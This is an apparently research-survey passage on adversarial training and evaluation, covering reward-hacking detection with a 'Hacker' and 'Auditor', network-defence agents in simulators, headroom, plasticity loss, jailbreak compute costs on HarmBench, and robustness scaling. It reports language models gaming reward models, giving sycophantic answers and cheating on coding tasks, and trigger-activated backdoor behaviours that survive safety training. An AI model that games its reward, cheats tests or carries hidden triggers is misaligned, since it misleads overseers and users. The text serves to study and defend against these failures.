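A hand-written verifier is fairly easy to repair, but many language models learn from a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which responses people prefer. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a "Hacker" to get high scores from a frozen reward model. An "Auditor" learned to recognise the Hacker's responses from the reward model's internal activity, and the Hacker learned to avoid detection.

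The Auditor needs examples of cheating, but a high score may simply mean that a response is good. Beigi and colleagues therefore gave each of the Hacker's responses a suspicion score,

S = (1 − C) × G.

G is the response's reward minus that of the response people preferred, divided by the reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses. C measures whether the reward model's internal activity has shifted in the same direction as it does from the rejected response to the preferred one. If the rejected response scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 4, then G is 2. The suspicion score is then 0.2 if C is 0.9, and 1.8 if C is 0.1. Cheating that shifts the activity in the preferred direction would get a low score and could escape detection.

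In the next stage, Beigi and colleagues trained an ordinary language model on the reward R multiplied by A^γ, where A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the response is genuine and γ sets how sharply a low estimate cuts the reward. A model based on Llama 3.1 gave sycophantic answers 67.6% of the time after ordinary training and 36.4% after training with the Auditor, while its helpfulness score barely changed (from 79.2 to 78.6). Cheating on coding tasks fell from 56.9% to 18.4%.

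Beigi and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the Hacker's responses, leaving out the Auditor. That reduced sycophancy to 43.1% and cheating on code to 32.3%, so the attacks were useful on their own. The Auditor stays frozen while the language model trains, so the model could learn the Auditor's weaknesses. They argue that the Auditor can withstand this because it has already trained against a Hacker that was trying much harder to deceive it.

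### Telling the three faults apart

The following checks start with the cheapest explanations and leave retraining until last.

1. Repeat the result with different random seeds for the policies as well as the simulator. The CAGE 4 evaluation script fixes only the simulator's seed, and Rice and colleagues found that two identical defenders could differ by up to 14.9 points on the same 100 simulated scenarios.
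2. Compare the reward with an outside measure of harm on the same recordings. If the defender scores well while users can't work or the attacker gets what it wants, the reward is at fault.
3. Compare the orders that each side gave with the actions that the simulator carried out and the points it deducted. Any unexplained difference points to the simulator or its accounting.
4. Change an arbitrary feature of the simulator, such as who moves first, or replay the episode in a more realistic copy of the system. If an attack stops working, the simulator may have made it possible. If a defence stops working, the policy probably depended on that feature.
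5. Retrain the defender against the attack without changing the reward or simulator. If it learns to stop the attack and still does its ordinary job, the original training had lacked suitable opponents. If it doesn't, the training method or the defender's network may be the limit.

Retraining too early can hide the cause of a failure. A defender may learn to stop an impossible attack, as the hiders did, and its improved score then makes the simulator look sound. The second, third and fourth checks are also worth running on a defender that appears successful, because the defender that disconnected all ten machines would never have produced a failure to investigate.

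More than one fault can be present. If a defender has a poor reward and also depends on a predictable attacker, correcting the reward will expose the other weakness.

### Testing outside the simulator

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) reports that most of the research it reviewed tested network defenders only in the simulator where they were trained. Many simulators are too abstract for policies trained in them to transfer easily elsewhere. A more realistic test uses emulation, in which real software runs on virtual copies of the network's machines. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) cites the original CybORG report, which found a success rate of only 66% when policies moved from the simulator to a matching emulation.

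Hammar and Stadler got much closer agreement between simulation and emulation. They emulated a network of 31 devices, with simulated clients and an attacker that ran real attack commands. They measured the alerts over 23,000 time steps, then built a simulator that produced alerts with the same statistical pattern. The attacker and defender trained in that simulator for 500 iterations of fictitious play. After each iteration, Hammar and Stadler tested the current pair in 500 simulated episodes and five emulated ones. They repeated the experiment with four random seeds.

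The defender performed almost as well in the emulation as in the simulator, and both sets of results levelled off after about 100 iterations. Testing throughout training gives stronger evidence than a single test at the end, because the simulated and emulated scores should have moved apart over time if the two sides had been learning to exploit errors in the simulator.

However, this game gave the attacker and defender few opportunities to exploit such errors. The attacker chose only when to begin and end an intrusion, and the emulation picked the attacker's commands at random in between. The defender chose only when to take the next action in a fixed order. The simulator's alert statistics came from the same emulation used to test the result, so a different network could have produced a larger gap. Hammar and Stadler did not test the defender on a real network, for safety reasons.

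If a simulator and an emulation use the same reward, agreement between their results can't show whether that reward is bad. A defender that disconnects every machine will score 0 in both. Hammar and Stadler's separate measurements of blocked client traffic were therefore as important as the comparison of rewards.

*Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (Hammar, 2024) calls this kind of emulation a "digital twin". *CSLE* (Hammar, 2026) presents a platform that uses the twin to correct the simulator. If a trained defender does badly in the twin, researchers collect more measurements, update the simulator and train again. Training entirely in the twin would be too slow with ordinary methods, because an attack or a defensive change can take several minutes there but only milliseconds in the simulator.

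Du and Kiekintveld avoided a separate simulator by training a defender in an emulated network of eight machines. As it gained experience, the defender learned a model of how the network behaved and did most of its practice inside that model. Training took three days on one graphics processor, and the defender's losses were about half those of two standard methods given the same amount of computation. Both attackers followed fixed scripts, so the experiment did not show whether an attacker could also learn there with a reasonable amount of time and computation.

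## How much can the defender still improve before it reaches a capacity limit?

The field has no standard statistic for how much room a defender has left to improve. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, uses the word "headroom" for something else, the share of a model's capability that safety corrections have not yet used up. For attack–defence rounds, a workable definition is the gap between the defender's present worst-case loss and its capacity limit, the lowest worst-case loss possible with its architecture and running budget. The worst-case loss then has three parts:

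worst-case loss = equilibrium loss + capacity gap + headroom.

The defender's loss has three parts. The equilibrium loss is the loss that remains even with the best possible strategy. The capacity gap is the additional loss that remains when the defender reaches its capacity limit. Headroom is the rest of the loss, which better training could remove.

In the two-site game, a defender that can only make fixed choices and always guards B has a worst-case loss of 3, which is 0.75 + 0.25 + 2. Training could remove the 2 by getting the defender to guard A. The 0.25 would remain until the defender could randomise, and nothing would remove the 0.75. Exploitability is the sum of the capacity gap (0.25) and the headroom (2), so 2.25 alone can't show whether more training would help.

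In *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2020) similarly distinguish an equilibrium among the strategies that networks of a given size can represent from one among all strategies. They limit the network size of both players, whereas the capacity gap assumes a limit only on the defender. They also prove that, under certain conditions, one network about K times as large can closely imitate a random mixture of K smaller ones if it receives a random number as input. A random input would let the two-site defender guard A three-quarters of the time and close its capacity gap. The proof shows that a suitable network exists, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

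### Why estimates of headroom can be wrong

A weak attacker makes the worst-case loss look smaller than it is. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) measured this error in games where the true figure could also be calculated. In Leduc poker, a small version of poker, its neural-network attackers found 86% of the true worst-case loss for a player that acted at random and 93% for a trained player.

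The error depends on the defender as well as the attacker. In a much larger poker game, the learned attacker found 98.9% of the exploitability of a random player but only 69% for a player that always called. An older method with hand-written poker knowledge found 64.6% and 99.1%, respectively. It did well against the second player because it was built on the assumption that opponents always call. No single correction factor would fix both attackers' results, so it's safer to test with several kinds of attacker and use the result that is worst for the defender.

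The capacity limit is also an estimate. Nobody can test every policy that a network could represent, so researchers have to use the best defender they have found. This gives

estimated headroom = true headroom − s − t + s*.

Here s is the loss that the attackers miss when testing the current defender, and s* is the loss they miss when testing the best defender found. The remaining term, t, is how far that best defender's true worst-case loss exceeds the capacity limit.

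The estimate can therefore be too low or too high. For example, the defender that always guards B has a true headroom of 2. If defender training never tries guarding A, the best defender found still loses 3, and the estimated headroom is zero. If training does find the defender that always guards A, but the attackers testing it miss the attack on B, its measured loss is 0 instead of 1, and the estimated headroom is 3. Overestimation is a particular risk after retraining, so both defenders need to be tested against fresh attackers.

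### A game with known optimal play

In *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?*, Raghu, Irpan and colleagues (2017) trained defenders in a game whose optimal strategy mathematicians had already worked out. The attacker tries to get one of its pieces to level K. On each turn, the attacker divides the remaining pieces into two sets. The defender destroys one set, and every piece in the other set moves up a level. The defender wins if it destroys all the pieces before any reaches level K.

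A piece on level i has the value 2^−(K−i), which is its chance of reaching the top if the defender picks sets at random. The sum of these values is the potential of the position. Joel Spencer proved that the defender can always win if the potential is below 1, and that the attacker can always win if it is 1 or more.

Suppose the goal is three levels up, so each starting piece is worth 1/8. With seven pieces the potential is 7/8, and the defender can win by always destroying the larger set. If the attacker splits the pieces as evenly as possible, three survive the first turn and one survives the second. The defender destroys that piece on the third turn. With eight pieces the potential is 1. The attacker can split them evenly each turn, so that four survive the first turn, two survive the second, and one reaches the goal on the third, whichever sets the defender destroys.

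When the pieces are on different levels, the defender should destroy the set with the higher potential. The surviving set then has at most half of the total potential. Moving up a level doubles each surviving piece's potential, so the total cannot rise. A piece at the goal would have a potential of 1 by itself, so no piece can reach the goal if the total starts below 1.

This makes the game a good check on estimates of headroom. If each game the defender loses counts as a loss of 1, the equilibrium loss is zero whenever the starting potential is below 1. The winning rule only compares two weighted sums, so even a linear network with no hidden layers can represent it. The capacity gap is therefore also zero, and every game a trained defender loses from such a position counts as headroom.

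The trained defenders had plenty of room to improve. Raghu and colleagues used three standard learning algorithms, and linear networks often failed to learn the winning rule when the game had many levels or the starting potential was close to 1. Networks with hidden layers did better, but they also did noticeably worse in harder games. Some rated an empty set as more dangerous than a set containing a piece, a mistake that became more common as the number of levels grew.

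A larger network therefore improved the results even though the smaller, linear one could represent perfect play. Anyone who didn't know the optimal strategy might have concluded that the linear network had reached its capacity limit, when it was only harder to train.

Defenders also did badly against unfamiliar attackers. Raghu and colleagues trained some defenders against an optimal attacker, which splits the potential as evenly as it can, then tested them against one that splits it unevenly. The defenders did significantly worse against the second attacker, even though uneven splits should be easier to handle. Defenders that had trained in alternation with a learning attacker did noticeably better, although they had not trained against this attacker either.

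Alternating training also made the defender look stronger than it was. With 15 levels and a starting potential of 1.1, the attacker can force a win, but the learned attacker lost to the learned defender. An attacker trained separately against an optimal defender won at the same settings. In the alternating run, the defender's measured loss fell below the equilibrium loss, which is impossible against a perfect attacker. In most simulators nobody knows the equilibrium loss, so the attacker's weakness would be mistaken for excellent defence.

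The game also shows why the share of correct moves is a poor substitute for worst-case loss. A network trained to copy the correct move in each position made fewer mistakes than a defender trained by reinforcement learning, but it won less often. More of its mistakes turned a winning position into a losing one.

### Tests to run at a plateau

When the defender's score levels off, researchers can change one thing at a time and measure the defender's worst-case loss again. A stronger attacker is a sensible first change, because the other results are unreliable if the attacker is too weak to expose that loss.

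| Change | If the measured loss changes | If it stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger attacker against the frozen defender | A higher loss means that the plateau hid a weakness | The measurement is more credible, but a better attack may still exist |
| Longer training for the same defender | A lower loss means that the defender had headroom | The defender may be at its limit, stuck, or no longer able to learn |
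| A reset network of the same size, trained against all the saved attackers | A lower loss means that the old defender had headroom that further training was failing to use | The network may be too small, or the training method or attackers may be inadequate |
| A larger network | A lower loss fits a capacity gap, but the larger network may only be easier to train | Size is probably not the obstacle, provided the larger network learned properly |
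| More computation per decision | A lower loss means that the defender can correct some mistakes if it has more time | Extra computation probably repeats the same misjudgement |

Training the defender for longer or resetting its network doesn't change its capacity limit, so any real improvement must come from headroom, the amount the defender could still improve before reaching that limit. If a reset network of the same size has a worst-case loss 5 points lower, the old defender had at least 5 points of headroom. A larger network or more computation per decision changes the limit, so an improvement could come from a reduction in either the headroom or the loss due to limited capacity.

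A larger network can also fail for reasons unrelated to the task. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that as ordinary networks grew, more of their units became inactive late in training and the signals that drive learning collapsed. Large networks with many of their connections removed mostly avoided this. So if a larger defender does no better, size may still be the problem, and it would help to check that the network was still learning or to try a sparse version. Changing the type of network is a related test, although in Go a transformer had the same weakness as the convolutional networks.

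Extra computation per decision makes almost any search program stronger, so measuring its effect against an attacker requires a baseline. Tseng and colleagues use how quickly a program's win rate rises, as it searches more, against a copy of itself with a fixed search budget. If the win rate rises much more slowly against an attacker, extra search corrects the weakness less than it improves ordinary play. None of their defended Go programs did well by this standard against the strongest attackers, although some did against weaker ones.

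### Too small, or no longer able to learn?

A defender can stop improving because its network has become worse at learning new tasks, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Forgetting is a separate problem, in which the network gets worse at tasks it has already learned. An attack–defence curriculum could plausibly cause both, because it changes the defender's task in every round.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long sequence of equally difficult image tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of object apart. The networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network, and some did worse.

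They found the same problem in reinforcement learning. A simulated ant had to walk while the friction of the floor changed every 2 million time steps. A standard algorithm learned well at first but adapted less well to each new change. Even when the friction stayed constant, performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode. Longer training would have been a misleading test of the network's capacity because it made the policy worse.

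Loss of plasticity may be milder when several agents learn together. Over more than 10 billion steps, *MEAL* (2025), a benchmark in which teams of agents learn one task after another, found a notably smaller loss than earlier studies had. This is probably because the network had a separate output section for each task, which kept the tasks from interfering with one another. A defender in attack–defence training normally lacks this separation because it doesn't know which attacker it is facing.

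The most direct way to detect loss of plasticity is to compare the old network with a new one. *AltNet* (2025) defines loss of plasticity as being unable to improve as effectively as a freshly initialised network. Dohare and colleagues made this comparison in another image task that added five new categories at a time. The network that kept training did better at first than one retrained from scratch on the same categories, but it was 5% less accurate once all 100 categories were in use. Both networks had the same architecture, so size could not explain the difference.

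Researchers can make the same comparison for a defender by training a new network of the same size against all the saved attackers. If the new network does much better, the old one was not too small to improve. If it reaches the same plateau and a larger network does better, limited capacity becomes a more likely cause, though the Erdős–Selfridge–Spencer results show that the larger network could also do better because it is easier to train.

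Retraining from scratch is expensive, and Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, developed a quicker test. They freeze the last layers of the network, then add two identical copies of those layers with new random weights. One copy learns and the other stays frozen. The output becomes

old layers + learning copy − frozen copy.

The outputs of the two copies cancel at first, so the switch doesn't immediately change the policy's behaviour. It doesn't change the number of weights being trained either. If performance then improves, the old layers had probably lost plasticity.

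The test distinguished between causes of a plateau in Atari games. Scores had stopped rising in both Phoenix and Assault, but the new layers doubled the final score in Phoenix and made no difference in Assault. At around 2,800 points, Assault starts to require an action that was useless until then, so the agent had stalled because it hadn't explored enough. A defender that has never tried the right response to an attack would have the same problem, and a reset would not necessarily solve it.

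Nikishin and colleagues call loss of plasticity the most likely explanation of the gains. The frozen layers still contribute to the output, so the network is larger and takes more computation to run. A gain could therefore reflect extra capacity as well as restored learning. A full reset at the original size would rule out extra capacity as a cause.

Unstable training can look like loss of plasticity. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that loss of plasticity usually causes a gradual decline, while instability in the network's estimates of future reward causes a catastrophic one. The two aren't always easy to tell apart, since the ant's performance eventually collapsed too. The paper also found that plasticity falls most very early in training, and that noisy observations make this worse. Network defenders may be especially prone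 to this loss because false alarms and missed intrusions add noise to what they learn from.

Some remedies work even when the exact cause is unknown. Dohare and colleagues kept networks learning by continually resetting a tiny share of their least-used units, and penalising large weights also helped. In *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 50 strategies and found that general regularisation techniques often beat those designed for reinforcement learning. If one of these remedies ends a defender's plateau without enlarging the network, the defender had not yet reached its capacity limit.

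### The cost of breaking a defender

Worst-case loss doesn't measure how hard the worst attack is to find. Timbers and colleagues give the example of a strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play. By this measure, it is just as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because each loses every game against its worst opponent. The researchers suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs.

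Tseng and colleagues define this as the least compute that can train an attacker to win a chosen share of games without using more computation per move than the defender. Experiments can only give an upper bound, since someone may find a way to train the attacker with less compute. Reaching a 50% win rate never requires more compute than training the defender did, because training a copy of the defender would give the attacker an even chance of winning. Their fresh attacker in Go used far less compute than that.

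This measure can reveal progress that the worst-case loss misses. In laser tag, attackers could still beat the defenders that Czempin and Gleave trained against populations, but they needed more training on average.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) plots the share of harmful requests that succeed against the computation spent on attacking a language model. The table shows the average number of arithmetic operations, in trillions, that three kinds of attack needed to reach a 50% success rate on HarmBench. The models are from the Qwen2.5 family, with sizes in billions of parameters.

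| Model size | Search using the model's internals | Rewriting by another model | Ready-made templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| 3 | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| 7 | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |

The internal search needed 20 times as much compute against the largest model as against the smallest, but much of that increase came from running a model 14 times as large. Adjusted for size, compute rose by a factor of about 1.4. The compute needed for templates rose only 2.8-fold, and they still succeeded on 94% of requests to the largest model within ten attempts, compared with 73% for the internal search.

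An attacker can choose the method that takes the fewest resources, so 22.8 is the relevant figure for the largest model, and 399.7 would greatly overstate its security. These figures also leave out the human work of inventing the templates, which later attackers can reuse.

Safety training can make a model harder to break with one attack and easier to break with another. The rewriting attack needed 44.8 trillion operations to break a version of Qwen3 with extra safety training, compared with 31.3 trillion for the original. But the internal search reached a 50% success rate against the retrained version after 189 trillion operations, while it never reached that rate against the original within ten steps. A researcher who used only one of these attacks would have reached the wrong conclusion about whether the defender had improved overall.

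### Does a larger model help?

In image recognition, larger models seem to be harder to fool. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fitted a trend line in which each tenfold increase in parameters lowers the attack success rate by about 13 percentage points. But its "attacks" included random noise, masks over parts of the picture and naturally unusual images, which are much weaker tests than an attacker trained against the model. The models also differed in architecture and training data, so size may not explain all of the improvement.

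Results for language models are less consistent. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues trained models with between 7.6 million and about 12 billion parameters to classify text, then searched for short additions to the text that would cause mistakes. When the task was to judge whether a film review was positive, a strong attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. In spam detection, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no apparent difference when the task was to compare the lengths of two words.

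Howe and colleagues then retrained the classifiers repeatedly, adding 200 new attacked examples each round to a pool that kept the old ones. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more computation overall. With enough rounds, the attack success rate fell below 5% for models of every size. Even the smallest network therefore had enough capacity to resist this kind of attack, although stopping every possible attack might take a larger one.

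Larger models also coped better than smaller ones when the added text was near the end of the input but no longer at the very end. No model reliably resisted text added at the beginning. Larger networks can apparently learn more from the same attacks, but this helps only against attacks fairly similar to those they trained on.

Attackers had the advantage at every model size. When the defender doubled its retraining compute, the attacker could keep a 2% success rate by less than doubling its own compute. The advantage shrank as the models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues. However, this extrapolates far beyond their results on classifiers, and Ehghaghi and colleagues' results for templates show that an attack that needs little compute may not follow the same trend.

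Canale reanalysed these experiments in October 2026 to see how much compute it took to bring the attack success rate down to 10% in spam detection. The compute needed grew roughly as the model's size to the power 0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times as large therefore needs about four times as much compute to reach the target, while its original training takes ten times as much. As a share of the original training compute, defence falls from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest one analysed.

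The exponent may be too low. The smallest models trained for 60 rounds and the largest for five, so the extra rounds may have inflated the estimated resources needed to defend small models. Among the four smallest sizes, which all had the same number of rounds, the estimated exponent was 0.25, but the interval ran from −0.37 to 0.87.

The same data show clear headroom in some classifiers that trained only against a weak attack, which added random text. Even at the best network sizes, the stronger attack's success rate against these classifiers was between 15% and 35%. In spam detection, its success rate was 10% or less against every network that had trained against it. The weakly trained spam classifiers therefore had at least 5 percentage points of headroom against the stronger attack, and they needed a better training opponent rather than a larger network to use it.

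Canale found something similar in a pilot study of hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off in language models. Trainers who knew the trigger needed only 128 to 256 examples to remove the behaviour, but when they didn't know it, the behaviour survived safety training in four of the five model sizes. The models had the capacity to unlearn the behaviour, but their training had to include the trigger.
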